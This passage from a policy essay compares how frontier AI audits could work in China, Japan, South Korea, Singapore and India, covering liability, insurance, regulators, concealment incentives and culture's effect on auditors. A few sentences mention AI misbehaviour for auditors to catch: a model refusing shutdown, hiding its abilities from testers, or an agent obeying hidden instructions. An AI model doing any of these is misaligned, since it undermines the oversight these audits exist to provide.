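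Chinese courts have occasionally held auditors liable for very large sums over bad audits. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had faked its accounts, to pay about 2.46 billion yuan (roughly $385 million) to some 52,000 investors. It held the company's audit firm jointly liable for the whole sum. The risk of a similar judgment would give an AI audit firm a strong reason to check its clients' records carefully.

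However, the securities regulator had punished Kangmei the year before. Until 2022, investors in China generally couldn't bring this kind of suit without an official penalty or criminal judgment. The court added much heavier consequences to facts the regulator had already discovered. Chinese prosecutors can also sue on the public's behalf over the misuse of personal information, so the state can bring cases that private victims might not.

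In the United States, private plaintiffs have been quicker to act. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. Families can bring these suits even if no official agrees with them. Such suits work much less well for catastrophic risks, because courts usually require a victim and a frontier audit is meant to find the danger before anyone is harmed.

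### Insurers and large customers

An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed an audit, or charge it a higher premium. This puts pressure on the developer only if it expects to need the cover. When courts award 10,000 yuan and claimants must prove fault, a Chinese developer has little reason to buy a large policy, and an insurer has little reason to pay for an expensive audit.

China has used the law to create demand for insurance in other industries. Since 2021 its Work Safety Law has required mines, chemical plants and other dangerous businesses to buy liability insurance, and their insurers must also help them prevent accidents. A similar rule for frontier developers could lead insurers to require an audit as a condition of cover. In 2023 the industry ministry and the financial regulator also published a plan to expand cybersecurity insurance, which would be a natural place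 to start.

Western insurers haven't solved this either. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes a risk doesn't need anyone to measure it. Losses from an AI catastrophe could be larger than any insurer could pay, so even a working insurance market would give developers too little reason to worry about the worst cases.

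Procurement looks more promising in China, because government bodies and state-owned companies buy a great deal of software. Since December 2023, a state testing center has published lists of processors, operating systems and databases that it considers secure and reliable, and public buyers already use these lists to choose what to buy. China could add an audit requirement for AI models without creating a new kind of institution.

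An official finding can quickly shut a company out of part of the Chinese market. In May 2023 the CAC announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed a security review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence, so nobody could disprove the suspicion of many foreigners that the review was retaliation for American chip controls. The finding had force in China even though it did little to persuade anyone elsewhere.

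### The case for a regulator that can say no

Most of these mechanisms are slow, and a defender of the Chinese system could reasonably question why anyone would prefer them. A lawsuit starts after the harm, and an insurer may wait until the policy is up for renewal. The CAC can withhold a filing number. If auditors reported to a regulator with that power, a serious finding could stop a launch the same day, even if there had been no scandal and no one had been harmed.

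The CAC can restrict a company's business within days, faster than an American court or insurer could, as it did with the ride-hailing company Didi. Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and on July 4 it ordered app stores to remove the app. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) for violating data and security laws. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023.

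The CAC also reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. Its power over launches also changes the models themselves. ChinaTalk concludes that models that pass the CAC's process have probably undergone both keyword filtering and training to align them with official values.

State enforcement can change what developers do, but the evidence comes mainly from content and data, where Chinese officials have clear rules and a strong interest. Even CAICT's work on reasoning models shows this focus on content. When it tested R1 with the fintech company Ant Group, it found sensitive categories in 6 percent of the model's reasoning and called this a new content security risk, ChinAI reports. The CAC may have held back a service because it could help someone build a weapon, but outsiders wouldn't know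 because the CAC doesn't publish refusals.

Speed also depends on the leadership's current priorities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Chinese leaders put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then promised new and better AI laws once DeepSeek's success had made them more confident. The same bad audit finding might have drawn different responses in 2023 and 2026. American enforcement also changes with elections, but private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the government's priorities.

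On December 6, 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of inspections of registered AI models and services. More than 60 percent of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labeled or used training data, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026). More than 200 services also failed to follow China's cybersecurity protection scheme. The bureau did not name the companies or say how many it had inspected.

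The filing already requires companies to check their training data, usually by assessing themselves. A rate above 60 percent makes it hard to believe that all the self-assessments were accurate, even though the police may have applied stricter rules, chosen suspicious companies or found problems that arose after the filing. The threat of a refused filing evidently didn't make companies careful enough about their data, or perhaps made them careful mainly about their paperwork. Still, the police found the problems, which a system of voluntary disclosure might not have done.

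### What companies hide from an auditor with a powerful friend

A developer will think twice before showing a problem to an auditor who reports to the CAC. Suppose it knows about a flaw that would delay a launch, and the delay would cost an amount *L*. If it hides the flaw, the auditor has a probability *p* of finding it anyway, and the company then suffers the delay plus a penalty *F* for concealment. Considering money alone, hiding the flaw is cheaper on average whenever

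*p* × (*L* + *F*) < *L*.

If the delay costs 100 million yuan and the auditor has a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw, the penalty must exceed 400 million yuan to make honesty cheaper than concealment. If the chance rises to one in two, a penalty of just over 100 million is enough. Better access for auditors therefore reduces the size of the penalty needed. The highest fine under China's Cybersecurity Law has been 10 million yuan since January 2026, far too little in either example. The CAC can also suspend a service, and fines under data-protection law can be much larger, as Didi's was.

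Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba have complained that the filing system is opaque, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight*. A company that can't tell whether a flaw will mean a week of repairs or a year off the market will be tempted to keep quiet about even small flaws.

Companies have some of the same fear of an auditor that publishes its findings, and Western companies hide things too. Anthropic's right to veto METR's October review was one response to that fear. But a company can usually survive a bad review more easily than a ban, so the temptation to hide things should be stronger where the auditor reports directly to a regulator that can stop the launch.

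Aviation has partly overcome pilots' reluctance to report their own mistakes to the regulator that can take away their licenses. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots on the regulator's behalf since 1976, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can normally avoid a penalty. China has had a similar system since 2004, run by a civil aviation university. Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents also threaten heavier punishment for concealment and allow leniency for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

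An AI auditor could work on similar terms. It might give a developer 30 days to repair an ordinary flaw before telling the CAC, but report the theft of a powerful model immediately. The developer would have to believe that officials wouldn't ask for the auditor's notes during those 30 days. Chinese pilots seem to have accepted a similar promise from a state university, perhaps because the aviation authority cares more about preventing crashes than punishing pilots. The CAC would have to show AI developers that it had the same priorities, and could start by listing the flaws a company may report without losing its filing number.

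## How much culture explains

An engineer who keeps quiet about a failed safety test may fear a penalty. The engineer may also think it rude to contradict the project head in front of colleagues. People often give cultural explanations like the second for auditing problems in China, but they seldom say what evidence would disprove them.

Culture here means the expectations about conduct that members of a group share and enforce on each other, mainly through approval and embarrassment. Laws, institutions and politics can also keep an engineer silent. The engineer may have signed a secrecy agreement that a court would enforce, the company may have no safety committee to report to, or a minister's praise for the model may have made criticism dangerous.

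Which explanation is right matters because the remedies differ. A government can repeal a law in months, but it has no such direct way to change people's idea of good manners. As a rough test, if conduct changes soon after the penalties do, culture was not the main thing keeping it in place. The test is imperfect because culture also affects which rules a country adopts and how seriously officials enforce them.

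### Four claims about Chinese auditing

Each of the usual cultural claims has a weak version that is true of every country, because employees everywhere dislike telling the boss about a mistake. To explain anything about China, a claim has to predict a difference between China and other places:

- Deference keeps auditors and staff from contradicting their superiors. Chinese auditors should therefore move further toward a boss's known opinion than auditors elsewhere do.
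- Personal ties, or *guanxi* (关系), soften judgments. Auditors with a connection to a client should criticize it less often, and the effect should be larger in China.
- Concern for face (*mianzi*, 面子), a person's standing in the eyes of others, suppresses written criticism. Chinese auditors should leave more out of their reports than foreign auditors do, even when a written finding would bring no penalty.
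- Chinese organizations prefer secrecy to disclosure. They should publish less than foreign ones even where disclosure is legal and commercially useful.

The claim about secrecy looks doubtful. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models but very few safety results, while the leading American developers keep their best models' weights private. A general taste for secrecy can't explain why the Chinese companies publish one and not the other, but commercial interest can, because open weights attract customers and talent, while bad safety results bring scrutiny from officials.

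### Hofstede, Gray and McSweeney

Most research on culture and auditing starts from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analyzed attitude surveys that IBM gave its staff around the world between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede compared the average answers from each country and described the differences along four dimensions:

- Power distance is how far people accept that power is unequal.
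- Individualism is how far they put themselves and their immediate family ahead of a wider group.
- Masculinity, in Hofstede's terms, is how much they value achievement and competition over care for others.
- Uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity.

The accounting scholar Sidney Gray linked these cultural dimensions to accountants' values in *Towards a Theory of Cultural Influence on the Development of Accounting Systems* (1988). In one of four hypotheses, Gray predicted that accounting would be more secretive in countries with high power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and less secretive in countries with high individualism and masculinity.

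This theory's prediction for China is mixed, although people cite it to explain Chinese secrecy. IBM's surveys did not cover the mainland, so Hofstede later estimated its scores. His estimates of high power distance and low individualism suggest secrecy, but he also estimated lower uncertainty avoidance than in the United States, which suggests less secrecy.

Gray did not test the hypotheses. *Cultural Influence on the Development of Accounting Systems Internationally* (Salter and Niswander, 1995) tested them with data from 29 countries. It found that the theory was best at explaining how companies reported their finances and relatively weak at explaining how countries organized and regulated the profession. Frontier AI auditing depends heavily on professional organization and regulation. *A Critique of Gray's framework on accounting values* (Heidhues and Patel) used Germany as a test case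 and judged the framework too simplistic to give much insight into a national accounting system.

Brendan McSweeney made the best-known attack on Hofstede's method in a 2002 article in *Human Relations*. He argued that employees of one unusual American company could not represent whole nations, and that some of the samples were tiny. Hofstede had 88 respondents from Hong Kong, 71 from Taiwan and 58 from Singapore, the three places in the survey with mostly ethnic Chinese populations.

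Hofstede answered in *Dimensions do not exist* (2002) that the surveys measured differences between countries, and that well-matched employees of one company were useful for this. The main differences had also appeared among 362 managers from about 30 countries who had no connection with IBM. By 2001, researchers had found more than 400 significant correlations between the scores and other data. But Hofstede conceded that in many practical cases "economic, political or institutional factors provide better explanations".

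This reply answers the complaint about IBM fairly well, but it doesn't justify using national scores to judge individuals, as many people do. In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), McSweeney quotes Hofstede's own figure that nationality accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variation in individuals' answers. If the difference between two equally large groups with bell-shaped scores accounted for that share of the variation, a random member of the more deferential group would score higher than a random member of the other about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups were identical. The gap is larger between the countries whose scores differ most, but an auditor who interviews one engineer in Beijing still learns very little from the engineer's nationality.

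### What auditors say they would do

A better approach is to study auditors themselves. *Cultural influences on judgments of professional accountants in auditor-client conflict resolution* (Patel, Harrison and McKinnon, 2002) compares senior accountants at the big international firms in Australia, India and Malaysia, who were given a description of a dispute between an auditor and a client. The Australians were less likely than the Indians and the Chinese Malaysians to resolve it by giving in to the client, and found that solution less acceptable.

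This result fits the claim about deference, and using the same group of firms removes some differences in training. But the study used only one imaginary dispute, and respondents may have described the conduct they think proper rather than what they would actually do. Malaysia also has different courts, regulators and politics from China, so we can't infer much about auditors in Shanghai from a result for Chinese Malaysians.

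Lin and Fraser compared China and the United Kingdom directly in *Auditors' ability to resist client pressure and culture* (2008). They asked 93 auditors how four things would affect an auditor's ability to resist pressure from a client: how specific the accounting standard was, how long the auditor had served the client, whether the auditor also sold the client consulting services, and how intense the competition was.

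British auditors thought all four factors mattered less than Chinese auditors did. The Chinese auditors gave significant weight to consulting and competition but not to the other two, while the British auditors did the reverse. Lin and Fraser explain the results by national culture. However, consulting fees and competition are commercial pressures, which auditors in a crowded market have good reason to worry about whatever their culture. The survey also measured auditors' beliefs about resisting pressure, which may differ from what they would do.

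Experiments inside China give more direct evidence on deference. *An Empirical examination of antecedents to Chinese auditors' judgments of professional scepticism* (Ying, 2016) reports an experiment in which practicing auditors at two local and two Big Four firms judged a case with or without knowing what the partner in charge thought about skepticism. They were more skeptical when the partner stressed it or when they did not know the partner's view, and less skeptical when the partner played it down. Those who felt more pressure followed the partner more closely. *The influence of partners' known preferences on auditors' sceptical judgements* (Ying, Patel and Dela Cruz, 2023) examines this effect further.

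So deference exists, but it makes auditors stricter when their boss is strict. Another of Ying's experiments had a similar result. Among Chinese accounting students in China and Australia, those who defined themselves more by their relationships were more skeptical than those who were more independent-minded. Ying's explanation is that they checked more carefully to avoid criticism from their superiors.

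It is less clear that any of this is distinctively Chinese, since all the auditors in the partner experiment worked in China. American auditors are also influenced by their superiors. In an experiment T. Jeffrey Wilks published in 2002, those who learned a partner's opinion before assessing the evidence reached judgments closer to the partner's than those who learned it afterward.

The effect of pressure from peers may differ more between countries. In *The influence of peer attitude and inherent scepticism on auditors’ sceptical judgments*, Ying, Patel and Pan (2020) found that informal advice from a colleague could make Chinese auditors more or less skeptical. They note that earlier experiments found an effect of peer pressure in Indonesia but not in the United States. This is evidence of a cultural difference, although it comes from comparing separate experiments with different cases and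 participants.

### Classmates

The claim about personal ties has the best data, because it concerns reports that auditors actually signed. At least two named auditors sign the audit report of every listed Chinese company. In *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, He, Pittman and colleagues counted a tie when a signing auditor had attended the same university as a member of the client's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit.

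A tie reduced the chance of a modified (less than clean) opinion by about 33 percent. If nine in 100 unconnected clients would receive one, about six in 100 similar connected clients would. The effect was generally larger when the connected director chaired the committee, had an accounting background or had studied in the same department as the auditor.

He and colleagues also found signs of worse audits in what happened later, including corrections to the accounts and punishments for irregularities. They checked these outcomes because an auditor who knows a director well might learn about errors early and get the company to fix them, leaving nothing to criticize. Connected auditors also earned higher fees.

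*Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern among auditors who had attended the same university as the client's executives. These auditors were more likely to give favorable opinions, especially to companies in financial trouble, and their clients more often had to revise earnings downward afterward.

These papers show that ties harm audits in China, but not that they do more harm there than elsewhere. A shared university is a crude measure of friendship, and a badly run company may prefer an auditor it expects to be friendly. American research cited by He and colleagues also found worse audits when a company's executives had previously worked for the audit firm, though other American studies found no harm. In South Korea, social ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with higher-quality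 earnings figures, which makes it harder to attribute the Chinese result to a common East Asian culture.

China may also look worse because it publishes more about its auditors. American companies did not have to name their individual auditors when He and colleagues did their research, so nobody could run the same test in the United States from public records.

The harm also varies within China. According to CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, school ties affect audits less when the audit firm is large or based far from the client, and more when the client is poorly governed. Large firms have more reputation to lose and may have better methods for catching mistakes. Regulators can influence who audits whom, even though they can't change how classmates feel about each other.

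### Parking tickets and penalties

All these studies have trouble separating norms from penalties, because people in different countries face both different expectations and different laws. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied United Nations diplomats in New York, who all faced the same penalties. The diplomats have legal immunity, so until late 2002 the city could give them parking tickets but could not make them pay. They mostly worked within a mile of each other and competed for the same parking spaces, so any differences in their conduct probably came from their home countries.

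Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats in New York ran up more than 150,000 unpaid parking tickets, worth over $18 million in fines. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption left more tickets unpaid, even after Fisman and Miguel allowed for national income. Diplomats from a country with Norway's reputation left about 80 percent fewer tickets unpaid than those from a country with Nigeria's.

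In October 2002 the city gained the power to take away the diplomatic license plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by more than 98 percent. The table gives the yearly average per diplomat for a few of the 149 countries.

| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Brazil | 30.3 | 0.23 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| China | 9.6 | 0.07 |
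| India | 6.2 | 0.55 |
| France | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| South Korea | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Japan | 0.0 | 0.01 |

Norms clearly mattered when there was no penalty, but the differences did not follow a split between Western and non-Western countries. Chinese diplomats left fewer tickets unpaid than Italian diplomats and more than Japanese diplomats. A country's level of democracy did not predict its diplomats' parking violations either. Once the city could punish them, the average Chinese diplomat left a ticket unpaid about once in 14 years.

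Even under enforcement, diplomats from more corrupt countries had proportionally more violations, but the totals were too small for the difference to matter much. Before enforcement, violations rose the longer a diplomat stayed in New York, and they rose proportionally fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries. Good habits seem to fade when nobody enforces them, which should also worry Western supporters of voluntary AI audits.

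Fear of punishment at home may still explain some of what looks like a norm, though Fisman and Miguel found little sign of this. Their search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories about diplomats' parking violations, and most of those did not concern diplomats from the outlet's own country.

A larger difficulty in applying the result to audits is that a lenient audit is harder to spot than an illegally parked car, because it may look exactly like a strict audit of a good company. Penalties can't work this well unless someone can detect the offense, which is why Gujarat's regulator needed a second team to repeat the auditors' readings. Still, Chinese accounting changed similarly when its rules did. Auditors became much stricter after the new standards of the mid-1990s, and Chinese culture can't have changed that much in a few years.

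### Attitudes in the laboratories

Much less is known about AI developers. Asia Society's observers at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai found that the laboratories treated safety mainly as a compliance obligation. They reported that developers followed government rules but already considered them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Several people argued that American chip restrictions made safety worse, because a company short of computing power would cut corners on testing.

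Incentives can explain such attitudes without reference to culture. A company whose regulator mostly checks content has reason to treat safety as paperwork, and Western developers have weakened their safety pledges under competitive pressure. The argument about chips may be sincere, but it also suits companies that want more chips. The accounts of these attitudes are also impressions from conversations with foreign visitors, and no one has measured how common the views are among engineers.

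One difference could be cultural in the narrower sense of a shared professional outlook. Chinese laboratories tended to describe artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work", while some American researchers imagine something closer to a new kind of being. An engineer who thinks of AI as a tool may see a model's refusal to shut down as an ordinary bug and, without meaning to hide anything, never report it as a warning sign.

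Even this outlook may be changing quickly. Paul Triolo, one of the observers, saw a major change in Chinese thinking about safety since the previous year's conference. Xi Jinping's speech had given safety official weight, and a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented safety as an engineering problem that requires testing throughout a model's life. A change within a year looks more like a response to events and political signals than a shift in deep values.

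The public in China is unusually confident about AI. In a poll that the communications firm Edelman published in November 2025, 87 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67 percent in Brazil, 36 percent in Britain and 32 percent in the United States. A larger 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones.

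Emerging economies include China, India, Nigeria and Brazil, which have few traditions in common. Rapid growth or good experiences with new technology might explain their optimism better than any national culture. In China, some respondents may also hesitate to criticize something the government promotes.

A public that trusts AI may put little pressure on developers to hire an auditor, and may accept a reassuring report too easily. But trusting a chatbot is different from trusting the people who inspect it, and the figures don't show how people in any of these countries would react to a critical audit.

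### Procedures that culture could affect

Culture has very little effect on tasks such as running tests on a model or comparing two sets of computing records. It is most likely to matter when an audit relies on someone saying something unwelcome.

An auditor could interview junior staff alone, in their own language and before meeting their managers. Employees can answer questions about events, such as "When did a failed test last delay a launch, and who decided?", more easily than questions about quality, such as "Is safety well managed here?", which require them to judge their boss. The auditor can also check answers about events against the launch records.

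Auditors also defer within their own team, following a partner's view when they know it. Two methods could help, and both would work just as well in Western countries. Each tester could write down a conclusion before hearing the lead auditor's, or the lead could make deference useful by telling the team at the start to look for reasons why the developer might be wrong.

A ban on personal ties between auditors and developers would be hard to apply, because many of China's AI researchers come from a few universities, such as Tsinghua and Peking University. It would be more practical to make auditors disclose where they studied and worked, and to have an unconnected auditor from another city repeat the most important checks. These measures would also help in the United States, where evaluators and developers often know each other socially.

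Anonymous reporting could help people who won't speak in an interview. *The influence of construal of self on internal auditors' judgments on whistle‐blowing* found that Chinese internal auditors who defined themselves more by their relationships were less accepting of whistleblowing and less likely to do it. Ying's students with the same outlook were more skeptical, so the same person might find a problem through careful checking and then be reluctant to report it. The internal auditors also tended to think themselves more ethical than their colleagues (a "holier-than-thou" bias), so a company that asks staff whether they would report a danger will probably get answers that are too optimistic.

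One solution is to ask every employee, including those with nothing to report, to fill in the same short form, so that sending one in doesn't mark anybody as a troublemaker. The auditor should collect the forms, because a manager might recognize the writer from the details. This approach removes much of the embarrassment of reporting but does little for someone who fears the police, especially since Chinese phone numbers and online accounts are tied to real names.

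Concern for face should affect written findings most, but this claim has the least evidence behind it. Chinese regulators named PwC when they published its failures, and the country's stock exchanges question listed companies' accounts in published letters, so written criticism is evidently possible when an authority wants it. An auditor could test the claim at a Chinese developer and a British one by comparing what staff write anonymously with what appears in the final report.

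If face does turn out to matter, auditors could discuss a finding privately before issuing it, describe the fault in the procedure without naming the engineer, and print the company's reply beside the finding. They should choose the grade from a fixed scale, because tactful wording can otherwise make a failed test read like a suggestion for improvement. They should also keep every draft, so that a later reviewer can see which findings were removed and who asked for the removal.

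## Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the Gulf states

The weakest condition for auditing differs from country to country, and most of these weaknesses come from a particular law, budget or owner. Being non-Western is therefore not the main obstacle. If it were, the same conditions would fail in Tokyo, Delhi and Abu Dhabi as in Beijing.

A major limit of this comparison is that these governments have rarely had to choose between protecting a national champion and acting on an awkward audit finding, because their developers are mostly smaller or further behind. In late 2026, the strongest public models came from American companies and the strongest open-weight models from Chinese ones.

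### Japan

Japan's developers include NTT, Sakana AI, Preferred Networks and SoftBank's SB Intuitions. Officials worry more about foreign models, but the AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 gives them little power over domestic or foreign developers. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), none of the law's 28 articles contains a penalty, and only one effectively addresses companies. Under that article, companies must cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases of harm, give advice and publish the names of offending companies, according to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

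In November 2026 a government working group admitted that some companies, which it did not name, had declined to help with official inquiries (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象*, 2026).

Japanese officials are willing to confront companies when the law lets them. In December 2023 an outside committee reported 174 new irregularities in vehicle testing at Daihatsu, a car maker owned by Toyota. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its cars, and the transport ministry later revoked approval of three models. The ministry could do this because car makers need its approval before they sell a new type of car. Japan does not require AI developers to get similar approval before they release a new system.

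On November 27, 2026, a panel outlined a bill to strengthen the Japanese government's authority over AI and add penalties, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The outline covers AI that could play a central part in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Providers would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer official requests for information. They would face penalties only for failing to report or defying an order, not for weak safeguards alone.

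*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections, and up to a year in prison for individuals. A company such as OpenAI could easily afford the fine. The power to inspect and demand answers would matter more to an auditor, because it would address the access problem the working group described.

The bill would also apply to foreign services whose use in Japan reaches a certain level, and Faisal lists DeepSeek among the companies it would cover. If Japanese officials ordered DeepSeek to hand over internal records stored in China, the company might need Beijing's permission under China's Data Security Law.

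Japan would still need people who could judge the answers. According to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the country's AI Safety Institute had 31 staff in April 2026, some of them shared with other bodies, while its British counterpart had roughly 200. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the resources to build its own tools or evaluate models itself. The institute had not looked for back doors or deliberate malfunctions, and had mostly written guides for companies. A tool for detecting harmful output that it published under its own name came from contractors including NEC, which sells its own language models.

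Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets a target of 100 within about three years and plans a certification scheme in the same period. The government put 8.8 billion yen (about $55 million) into the expansion. In July, the Cabinet Office promised in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that the institute would evaluate frontier models proactively.

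The independence of Japan's AI Safety Institute would remain in question even with more staff. The Cabinet Office says part of the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, which gives it a reason to soften findings that would slow adoption. The institute's access to models is also limited for now. Its October 2025 agreement with Anthropic mainly covers exchanging information and developing tests, and access to unreleased models is not among the main items listed.

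### South Korea

South Korea has a stronger group of developers, including LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver and Upstage. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. But the European Union's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

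According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the safety duties apply to a model only if the computing used to train it exceeds a threshold and its operation may pose a systemic risk. A draft notice described by Baker Botts generally sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations, such as one multiplication).

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about

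6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is roughly an eighth of the threshold, so the developer would have none of these safety duties even if the model were good at hacking. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters at each step, which lowers the total further. A developer can also train a fairly small model on the output of a stronger one. Japan's working group wants to define its targets by what a model can do, which avoids this problem but requires testing the model first.

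A developer above the threshold must manage safety risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't make the developer hire an independent auditor, so the ministry gets the company's own account, much as China's internet regulator gets a self-assessment in the filing. Developers of AI for sensitive uses, such as medicine or hiring, must try to get their systems tested or certified beforehand, and public bodies must give preference to certified products. These rules could eventually create paid work for auditors.

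Penalties are the weakest part of South Korea's law. A company can be fined for refusing an inspection or ignoring a corrective order, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), but the maximum is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to AlgeriaTech. The fine proposed in Japan is about 30 times as large, and European regulators can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales.

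The government has also suspended the fines for at least the first year. Yoo (2026) reports that the grace period also covers fact-finding investigations, but AlgeriaTech says the ministry can still investigate and issue orders. Yoo's report is more reliable and came out as the government confirmed the rules. If it is right, a developer faced little risk in 2026 from a bad result or from refusing to discuss it.

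South Korea's AI oversight has a mixed record on independence from the government. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the country's AI safety institute opened in November 2024, before the Act became law. The institute is part of a state-funded research institute under the science ministry. The same ministry enforces the Act and pays for a program to build national AI models, so it would be investigating companies whose success it wants to take credit for. But the ministry has been willing to embarrass those companies. In January 2026 it dropped two of the program's five teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen and was faulted for a lack of originality, so the case doesn't show how the ministry would handle a dangerous model.

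South Korea has gone further than the United States in limiting companies' power to choose their own auditors. After a huge accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo, parliament changed the law so that a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must use one picked by the financial regulator for the next three. Companies have complained about higher fees. The rule is similar to the auditor assignment tested in Gujarat, but it is national law. The government could apply it to AI developers if it first required them to have an auditor.

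### Singapore

Singapore's best-known models are the SEA-LION family. AI Singapore, a publicly funded program, builds them for Southeast Asian languages, partly by adapting other developers' open models. The country has no general AI law. It has focused on testing, starting in 2022 with AI Verify, a voluntary set of tests based on 11 principles. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the regulator IMDA, now maintains the tests.

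In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that matched 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in 10 industries. The results came out that May.

The testers examined finished applications, such as a company's customer service assistant, rather than the underlying models. The foundation argues that much of the risk arises in the application. A hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a shop, and connecting a model to an organization's own data and software adds places where it can fail. The organizers advised testers to examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers.

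The pilot found that automated tests were not enough and that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing a test to interpreting its results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. Other countries that copied the scheme could download Singapore's tools for free, but they would still have to pay people who can recognise mistakes in a local hospital or bank.

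A permanent version of the pilot opened in July 2025 and was still running in May 2026, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA also wrote a voluntary starter kit for testers. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks it covered at first: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. These differ from the risks of a model helping someone build a weapon or hiding its abilities from testers.

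A frontier auditor needs access that these testers did not have. If a bank builds its chatbot on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, a tester hired for the bank normally sees what the bank sees, not the training records and launch approvals that the developer keeps in California. The pilot is still useful to frontier auditing because it trained testers and gave the testing firms paying customers other than AI developers, which makes it easier for those firms to risk offending a developer.

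One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and IMDA both promotes and regulates the technology industry. Singapore's testers can seem more neutral than China's, partly because they have no domestic frontier developer to protect. But the government has a financial interest in a foreign one, because its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, helped lead a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. This doesn't mean that IMDA would treat Anthropic leniently, but a rival developer could reasonably ask whether it would.

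### India

India's government supports AI developers including Sarvam AI, which presented a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026, and BharatGen, a university-led project. The government's main AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025), states that the country doesn't need a separate AI law for now and should start with voluntary measures. Some of these may later become compulsory and be enforced by sector regulators, such as those for banking or telecoms.

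India's government considered audits part of a different approach from the one in its guidelines. The Press Information Bureau (2025) explained in December that the guidelines create no new legal mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. They set up a coordinating group and an expert committee, and assign research, draft standards and testing to the AI Safety Institute. The guidelines give none of these bodies the power to make a developer open its records. Mohanty, writing about self-regulation in India, proposed that companies carry out voluntary audits "where feasible".

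India has plenty of auditors in general. It has several hundred thousand chartered accountants, and its national cybersecurity agency has approved about 200 firms to audit computer systems. Once data protection rules from November 2025 are fully in force, organizations that the government designates as especially significant will need a yearly audit by an independent data auditor. They will also have to check that their algorithms don't threaten people's rights.

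India has few people who have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. It also has few places to learn how, because the developers that employ or invite such testers are mostly in San Francisco, London, Beijing and Hangzhou. According to the guidelines, Indian regulators have limited capacity too. India therefore fails to meet the first condition, an independent auditor, mainly because it has few suitable auditors at all.

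This kind of failure is easier to repair than political control. A security firm that already looks for flaws in a bank's software could learn to test whether an AI agent obeys hidden instructions. India also has good local evidence from the Gujarat experiment on how to design audit contracts.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

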